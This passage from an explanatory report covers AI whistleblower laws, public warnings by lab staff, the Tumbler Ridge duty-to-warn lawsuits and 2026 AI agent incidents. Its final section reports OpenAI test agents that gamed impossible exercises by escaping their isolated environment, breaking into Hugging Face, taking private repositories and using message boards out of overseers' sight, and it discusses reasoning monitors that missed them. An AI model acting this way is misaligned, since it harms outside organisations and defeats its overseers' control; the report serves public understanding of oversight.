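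Illinois copies California's clause but adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of disclosures. It also amends its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the act. Since that provision doesn't specify a recipient, METR thinks it may cover disclosure to the press. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which protects contractors as well as employees.

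### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Anthropic supported SB 53, but said in its letter of support that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against such a patchwork. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the order directs the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws, and threatens to deny states that do not comply money for high-speed internet in underserved communities.

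An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it. New York finalised its act in March 2026, three months after the order, and Illinois followed in July. Capitol News Illinois reports that at the Illinois signing, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation and presented the state laws as the start of a national framework.

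SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Congress could therefore take over incident reporting without a dispute with California. A federal law that removed the state rules without replacing them would affect insiders more. Elena could no longer report a broken framework as a violation of state law, and Marcus would lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

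## Public warnings by AI company staff and the federal whistleblower bill

The state laws and the EU's directive mainly protect insiders who report to an authority or a manager. The two best-known warnings from inside AI companies were made to the public instead. In 2024, former OpenAI staff challenged agreements that let them keep their shares only if they stayed silent, and in September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X. In both cases, the insiders feared dangers that did not involve breaking the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect some reports of such dangers.

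### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million according to Sayidali and colleagues. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, as the news site Vox revealed that May, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee was content or was protecting their shares.

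After the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former staff from their promises.

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that insiders had also complained to the SEC, the American securities regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to seek the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids impeding communication with the commission. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that the rule applies even if the restriction never stopped a report. The complaint could therefore succeed without proof that OpenAI's models were dangerous.

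Staff who wanted to report the danger itself had no such rule to cite. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four promises:

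- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

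The last promise would burden a company most, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed. But the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, which is close to the EU directive's rule on going public.

The companies' changes mostly addressed the first demand, on agreements that forbid criticism. Anthropic said in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden criticism of the company, and that it would stop using such clauses and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. None of these changes protected employees who published confidential information, and a company can change its own policy at any time.

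### What Coxon said and how much of it was inside knowledge

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward AI that improves itself. He hoped American developers would agree to pace their work, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

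The seven posts consisted almost entirely of Coxon's judgements. He cited no document or test result, and did not allege that either company had broken a law or its own safety framework. He did report what his colleagues thought and felt. He wrote that executives and senior researchers who spoke moderately to the press had expressed fear in private. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

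Within a day, some of Coxon's colleagues had confirmed this claim, although claims about private conversations are usually impossible to check. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. These replies are good evidence that senior staff hold the belief, but not that it is right. The admission that there is no plan is more useful to a regulator, who could ask Anthropic how it intends to control systems more capable than its staff and judge the answer.

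Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity by leaving, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). His shares had probably not vested, so he would have lost them even if he had resigned quietly. Kokotajlo had faced a harsher choice, because OpenAI threatened to take away shares he already owned.

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, along with Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. According to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), Coxon said the companies worked on the principle of "Move fast, break things, fix them later", and that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. His testimony, like the posts, was mostly opinion.

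OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend the hearing after the office of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that it could subpoena them (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Their representatives, and Meta's, stressed the benefits of AI and their attention to safety but could not quantify the worst-case risk, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026).

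Menin has proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that follow from their reports. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes her inviting current employees to come forward. An employee in San Francisco who accepted would probably have had no protection for testimony about a danger that broke no law, because California's AI law does not list a city council among the permitted recipients of protected reports.

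### The response in Washington

Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days of Coxon's posts. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House leaders did not share this urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections.

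The bill with the most powerful sponsors came from Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. It would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). That article also credits Coxon with bringing the three together, which is doubtful because Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that Thune had already been working on the legislation "for quite a while" in late July, and Cruz described it in September as still in progress. Later that month President Trump signed an agreement with AI companies that consisted of voluntary steps.

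Some lawmakers thought Coxon had made things worse. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the day of the New York hearing. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno cited Coxon and Hubinger and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that might lead to their extinction.

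The Democrat has a point, because lawmakers can do little with an untestable forecast of extinction. Moreno's complaint is weaker, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose material risks. If its senior researchers believe AI could cause extinction, keeping quiet would treat investors worse than saying so.

### What the federal bill would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) on 15 May 2025, and House members introduced a companion bill, H.R.3460, the same day. The Senate bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum level of computing power or revenue, so staff at a start-up would have the same rights as staff at OpenAI.

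Elena, Marcus and Tom all work on Tolland's models in San Francisco. The bill would protect Elena, who sells the models, as fully as Marcus, who tests them. Tom also tests them, but for an outside firm. The bill would stop his employer from firing him over a report, but Gitau and colleagues think it would not stop Tolland from retaliating against him. This is among the gaps that Sayidali and colleagues criticise most sharply, because outside testers may be the first to notice that a developer has reported their results selectively.

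The bill protects reports about two things. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art system, by theft or otherwise. Marcus could therefore report an unencrypted copy of Tolland's model on a contractor's laptop before anyone stole it. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

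The part of the bill about danger addresses the complaint in the 2024 letter, because it applies even when no law has been broken. Its key phrase comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees. In a 2010 case about a dismissed police chief, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. Tolland's test of 3 March would be strong evidence on all three factors, since the model had written a working attack on named equipment and the release was four weeks away. Coxon's posts described a far graver harm but not specifically how it would happen, so they might not have met the standard even if he had sent them to the attorney general.

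Gitau and colleagues want to delete the bill's words about a failure to respond. They argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could defend itself by citing any cosmetic measure. They somewhat overstate the difficulty, because the bill also protects an employee who "reasonably believes" that conduct is a violation. If Tolland answered the March test with a single meeting, Marcus could reasonably believe that was inadequate. The wording would be a bigger problem on 4 March, when Tolland had not yet had time to respond. An employee who went straight to the authorities that day might have no protection, even if managers were likely to bury the result.

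Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the bill's standard as good faith. The bill's wording is stricter because it requires a reasonable belief, and a sincere belief can still be unreasonable.

Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act. The list does not include journalists or the public, so the bill would not have protected the 2024 letter or Coxon's posts. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure on conditions much like the EU directive's. Federal employees already have a version of this protection, although Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from certain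 flights.

### Complaints, remedies and contracts

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The bill borrows its rules of proof from aviation law. These rules match SB 53's, including the requirement that the employer provide "clear and convincing evidence".

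Employees may misunderstand the time limits. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but the employee must first file with the Labor Department, and the aviation procedure allows only 90 days to do so. Someone who spends four months looking for a new job before calling a lawyer could miss that deadline.

An employee who wins a case under the bill would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill does not mention shares, which make up 44 to 57 percent of engineers' pay at Anthropic, according to self-reported figures. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention shares explicitly, partly because a court recently held that stock options are not wages.

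Suppose Marcus earns $250,000 in salary and $250,000 in shares each year, and his case takes two years. Twice his lost salary would be $1 million, equal to the salary and shares he lost. The award would include nothing extra to deter Tolland, and if the shares had tripled in value, it would fall well short of his losses.

No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into arbitration first. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, concludes that the bill would override nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. The bill would override them only for the reports it protects. OpenAI could still have tied Kokotajlo's shares to a promise not to criticise it in public, provided the agreement left him free to contact the authorities. Gitau and colleagues would also ban any agreement that staff could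 reasonably take as forbidding a protected report. That would help people who never learn that a clause is unenforceable, but contracts could still restrict public criticism.

Neither version of the bill has made much progress. BillTrack50 lists the Senate committee referral of May 2025 as the last action on S.1792, and AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists nothing after the House introduction. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the protections' best chance of a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains a whistleblower clause. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

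### Secrets, false alarms and office disputes

The trade secrets objection is stronger against the federal bill than against California's law, because employees could report to any of the 535 members of Congress. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in the chamber, even if they read out a company's secrets. The bill may also protect employees too little. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who confidentially pass trade secrets to officials, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. The whistleblower bill protects only "lawful" acts. If Marcus sent technical files about a danger that broke no law, Tolland could argue that he had misused its secrets and so had no protection. An express immunity for confidential reports to a few designated offices would address both problems.

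Designating offices to receive reports would also make sense for national security. A report that explains how to steal a model is valuable to a foreign spy, and the bill does not require anyone to send or store it securely. But the bill also lets staff report weak security before a theft, when the company can still fix it. On balance, the security concerns favour passing the bill with a more secure reporting channel added.

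False alarms would certainly occur. A confidential one takes up a few hours of an official's time and may keep the company answering questions for a week, but it has a much smaller effect than a mistaken post that 100 million people read. Staff who trust the official route have less reason to post on X first. Requiring reports to identify a specific danger would also filter out those that express only general pessimism about AI.

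An employee who expects to lose their job might report a danger mainly to gain protection. Companies can reasonably worry about this, since "clear and convincing" is a demanding standard and memories of a poor performer's mistakes may not meet it. Records from before the report usually would meet it. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if the punishment came within 90 days of the report, as California does. This presumption seems to add little for honest claimants, who can already use the timing as evidence, and it would make tactical reports more attractive.

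It is hard to tell from outside whether a company fired an employee for raising concerns or for the reason it gives. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denied discriminating. Accounts of OpenAI's October 2026 firings conflict in a similar way. A Labor Department investigation would at least require the company to support its stated reason with evidence.

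### When silence becomes a violation

Suppose an unreleased Tolland AI agent obtains passwords for a power grid, and Tolland tells no authority. An engineer in Texas wants to report this. If no federal law requires companies to disclose such incidents, she has to rely on the bill's clause about danger, which requires her to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific and that Tolland responded badly. Tolland will reply that it shut the agent down and had the passwords changed, and the two sides may spend a year disputing whether that was enough.

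If a federal law required companies to report such incidents within 72 hours, the repairs would no longer affect whether she could report. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that the incident fell under the law, that Tolland knew of it and that 72 hours had passed without a report. Missing the deadline would breach federal law and so count as an "AI violation" under the bill. She would not have to estimate how many people might have died. Tolland's claim to confidentiality would also be weaker, because it already owed the authority the same basic facts.

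Incident reports are often confidential, so she might not know whether Tolland had filed one. A manager's message that "we are keeping this one internal" would probably give her reasonable grounds to believe it had not. Hearing nothing more about the incident would not be enough.

The federal bill counts only breaches of federal law, so a breach of a state reporting duty does not yet qualify. California's labour code protects staff who report such a breach, but an engineer in Texas may not be able to use it. Gitau and colleagues would therefore add breaches of state AI laws to the bill.

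The voluntary programme described in House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would not help her either. Companies and others could report AI flaws to a federal standards agency, which could produce useful data, but companies would not be required to report.

Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the whistleblower bill, wants Congress to make incident reporting mandatory. His proposal in *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026) would cover incidents during internal training and testing, and would require companies to preserve the logs. Deleting the logs would then also be a violation, and an engineer with server access could notice it without having to judge how dangerous the agent was.

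## Warning the police about dangerous chatbot users

An AI developer can learn that one of its users may be about to hurt someone. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account because of violent content but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia. Survivors, bereaved families and the province are now suing OpenAI in California for failing to give a warning.

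### What OpenAI saw and how the public found out

Over several days that June, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (AP, 2026). OpenAI saw no credible or imminent planning, so it closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

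After OpenAI banned her, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. The company's system for spotting banned users who return did not detect her, and OpenAI found the new account only after her name became public. The ban therefore achieved little, and no one who could visit her knew about the chats.

On 11 February, the day after the shooting, OpenAI representatives discussed a possible Canadian office with a British Columbia official in a meeting arranged weeks earlier. The next day, the company asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to a provincial statement quoted by Global News, OpenAI did not tell anyone in the government that it might have evidence about the shooting. The company did give the RCMP information about Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT.

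The public learned of the ban from *The Wall Street Journal* about ten days after the shooting. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, according to heise online's *Rampage in Canada*. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* says that about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the Canadian police and that management decided against it. Fortune (2026), summarising the same report, attributes the decision to the employees themselves.

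Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa within days. In April the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

### The lawsuits

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026. Their complaints, as reported by Legal Newsline, allege that a specialised safety team found a credible and specific threat to real people, and that OpenAI's leaders overruled the team. The leaders allegedly feared that notifying the authorities once would oblige the company to do so whenever the team found a user planning violence.

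Thirty people who were at the school filed further suits on 2 September. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. The new complaints allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, rejected the safety team's advice to call the RCMP. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they allege "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision. Plaintiffs use this legal phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and said that the investigators report to Kwon.

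The province filed its own suit on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. In a motion that became public on 7 December, described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company also argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". It added that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures help OpenAI less on the duty to warn than against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, because 1,800 refusals gave the company many reasons to look more closely at her, even if some had nothing to do with violence.

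### The Tarasoff decision

The psychotherapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at the university, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. The officers found him rational, got him to promise to stay away from her, and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

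American law does not normally require people to protect others from a third party. In 1976 the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists. A therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which may mean warning them, telling the police or doing something else, depending on the case. Under California's current statute, therapists meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect and 17 that only permit it.

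The Tarasoff case is weak support for the claim that one telephone call would have been enough, since Poddar's clinicians did call the police. The RCMP also already knew of Van Rootselaar from earlier contacts over her mental health. But if officers had also had her chats, they would have known more than either the police or OpenAI did separately. A call might well have led to a visit, though nobody can show that it would have stopped her.

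### Three elements applied to a chatbot company

The duty depends first on a special relationship. A therapist examines the patient in person, has professional training and can often start the process of confinement. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its staff never look at most of their conversations, so it would be odd to treat all users as patients. Van Rootselaar's account was different once reviewers had read it and considered calling the police. Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in the California cases, has also said that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. People confide in chatbots much as they would in a counsellor, however companies describe the product in their terms of service.

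There must also be a serious danger that the company recognised or should have recognised. OpenAI's threshold was narrower because it required the danger to be imminent. The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent and still have missed a serious danger. If the safety team found a credible threat, as the plaintiffs allege, this element would be fairly easy to prove. In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make when people at the company had read the chats.

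The plaintiffs' weakest point is probably the requirement of an identifiable victim. Poddar's therapist knew whom he meant to kill. The complaints refer to a threat to "real people", but the public accounts of the June chats do not mention a named target or a school. Lior notes that some courts after *Tarasoff* asked only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others required a closer link between the danger and a particular victim. A warning to the police can be less precise than a warning to the victim, since officers can investigate a person without knowing whom that person might attack. A new law could sensibly drop the identifiable-victim requirement for police referrals, but a court applying *Tarasoff* may feel bound by it.

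*Tarasoff* is California law, and a court in British Columbia would not have to follow it. Moving the cases, as OpenAI has requested, could therefore affect their outcome.

### The case for a duty, and how many alarms would be false

Lior argues for extending the duty because a company that has special knowledge of a grave threat, and can easily pass it on, is in much the same moral position as the therapist. Confidentiality is also less of an obstacle for the company. Therapists owe their patients secrecy under professional codes and the law of evidence, whereas the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law that would bind a chatbot company in the same way.

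A ruling by Judge Corley on 3 December gives this some support. OpenAI had opposed publication of Van Rootselaar's chats, partly by citing the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge found OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the act does apply, it lets a provider voluntarily give information to the authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

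The main difficulty is that very few users are dangerous. Suppose Tolland runs a chatbot with 100 million users, of whom one in a million is planning an attack. Its automated filter flags 99 percent of these people and one in a thousand harmless users. Human reviewers then read every flagged account and refer 90 percent of the dangerous users and 1 percent of the harmless ones to the police.

| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
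|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the filter | 99 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Referred to the police | 89 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |

The filter is far more accurate than any real predictor of violence is likely to be, yet about 999 of every 1,000 flags are false because it correctly flags 99 of the hundred dangerous users but also flags about 100,000 of the hundred million harmless ones. Human review removes most of the false flags, but eleven of every twelve people referred to the police are still harmless. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they read the same words that misled the filter.

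Now suppose Tolland loosens its criteria so that reviewers refer 95 percent of the dangerous users and 3 percent of the harmless ones. The police hear about five more dangerous people and about 2,000 more harmless ones, or about 400 false alarms for each additional dangerous person referred.

Whether that is too many depends on what the police do next. Many people would accept a thousand quiet conversations at the door for a chance to stop 89 attacks. They might think differently if armed officers sometimes confronted a frightened teenager, or if referrals stayed on file for years. Police records can also help officers judge who is dangerous, since they may show that one person on the list has just bought a gun and another writes crime novels.

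### Surveillance and users who leave

To find dangerous users, a company has to scan everybody's conversations. Many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats to the police, as Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. Lior warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to watch their users more closely and let governments collect what they find. Scanning required by the state may also conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposed a police-reporting rule soon after the shooting. His *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) argued for more openness about how companies handle such cases.

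A duty to warn may also lead people with violent thoughts to stop talking about them. Therapists worried about this after *Tarasoff*, and a chatbot user can leave much more easily than a patient. According to OpenAI's filing, after a series of cautious replies, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the newer version of ChatGPT and would use another AI model, and her use fell by more than 90 percent. She was reacting to the replies and not to any threat of a police report, but a reporting rule that applied to only one company would presumably drive away more users like her. That is a reason to apply the same rule to all companies, though even then it would not reach someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

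A duty that depends on what a company knows may also encourage companies to avoid finding out. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, proposes a narrow duty that begins only once an automated system has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case. This would have covered the June 2025 account without requiring companies to read everything. But a company could avoid the duty by leaving flags unreviewed. A father's lawsuit against Google alleges that its systems flagged his son Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks before Gavalas took his own life, and that Google never restricted the account. If nobody reviewed those flags, Lior's proposed duty would not have applied. Lior expects courts to reject this kind of wilful blindness, but a statute could address it more reliably by requiring human review of the most serious flags.

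### What OpenAI changed and what lawmakers have proposed

Under its August 2025 policy, OpenAI "may refer" an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Some months before February 2026, the company consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and loosened its criteria so that reviewers could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary's letter states that under the revised criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

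If those rules were already in force before the shooting, rechecking old bans might have identified the account in time. Solomon announced in March that OpenAI would recheck earlier cases and refer any that met the new standard to the RCMP. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that the company did not specifically confirm this.

OpenAI also promised Canada direct contacts with its police and better detection of banned users who return. By late April the company's wording was firmer, and its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted person for the company to contact if they seem to need support. OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them again. Tim Marple, who worked on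 OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining such safety systems are those who profit from them.

Eby wants reporting to be mandatory, and said after a call in March that Altman had agreed to help develop recommendations for it, according to CJDC-TV. On 10 June the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34, which would set safety requirements for chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. Companies would need crisis intervention protocols for users who express a desire to commit violence or harm themselves, Global News reports. Such protocols could include anything from displaying a helpline number to calling the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls,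 AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a duty of this kind on hosting services, which are companies that store content for their users. They must promptly inform the authorities if they learn of something that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. It is less clear whether the article covers private conversations with a chatbot.

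### What the staff disclosures added

Laws on AI incidents mostly require a report after the harm, which would have been too late in Tumbler Ridge. Such a report would also have left out the most revealing fact, that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police. O'Leary's letter resembles a good incident report. It covers the flag, the human review, the ban, the second account and the planned fixes, but it explains the decision not to call the police in one sentence, saying that the account did not meet the threshold. Nothing in the letter is known to be false, but it does not mention the debate.

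The debate matters because it helps show what went wrong and how to fix it. If everyone who read the chats thought them harmless, OpenAI needed better criteria or better training. If trained reviewers wanted to call the RCMP and managers refused, OpenAI needed to change who makes the decision. The debate also helps show whether the company recognised a serious danger, as *Tarasoff* requires.

The anonymous accounts revealed that there was a discussion but have not settled who ended it, and some of the people familiar with the matter may not have been employees. The reviewers' testimony and messages could show who ended it, if the lawsuits get far enough to produce them. The province has had trouble getting even the chats, which Sharma said in September OpenAI had refused to share (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

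An employee who called the RCMP on their own in June 2025 would have taken a considerable risk. The danger came from a customer, and OpenAI had broken no clear rule that the employee could report. California's SB 53 was not yet in force, and its whistleblower clause doesn't cover dangers on this scale or reports to foreign police. If a law required companies to refer such users to the police, staff could report a manager's refusal as a violation, just as they could report an incident that a company unlawfully concealed.

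## The agent incidents of 2026 and what was reported

In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through tasks on their own using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test. By mid-September, three more cases were public. OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board and had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Of its three cases, OpenAI formally reported only the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office.

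### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to attack a piece of software through one particular flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the exercises in an isolated environment with some safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. Some exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet and went to Hugging Face for clues. They ran their own code in Hugging Face's live systems, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data.

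| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity by an agent and internet access that the rules did not allow |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that an internal service has an intruder with administrator powers, and take it offline |
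| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

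It is harder to tell when the AI Office learned of the incidents. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed it "bilaterally" before their incidents became public. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published on 21 July. If "public" refers to OpenAI's own announcement, the office must have heard on one of those two days. That notice may have been informal, with a formal report later.

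These dates make it hard to accuse OpenAI of reporting the break-in late. The reporting period for harm to Hugging Face could not start before the harm did, on 11 July at the earliest, and OpenAI says nobody at the company linked its agents to the attack until 20 July. On 17 July, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The warning signs of May, June and early July are more relevant to the duty to mitigate. Within six weeks, staff had seen an agent on the internet, let a test continue after it set off an alarm, and found a serious compromise of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests two days later, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

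OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. But on 27 June, responders had already found agents using an internal service as a message board. A regulator would therefore have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's, a question that also arose with the analyst and the committee at Tolland. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

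OpenAI now runs a system that reads models' written reasoning during tests and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. The company also admits that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July. OpenAI already had monitoring of this kind, but had concentrated it on agents that write code inside the company. Whether this resembles the case of the tugboat without a radio depends on what it would have cost to extend the monitoring to the riskiest tests.

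### RubyGems, the wiki and Anthropic's three organisations

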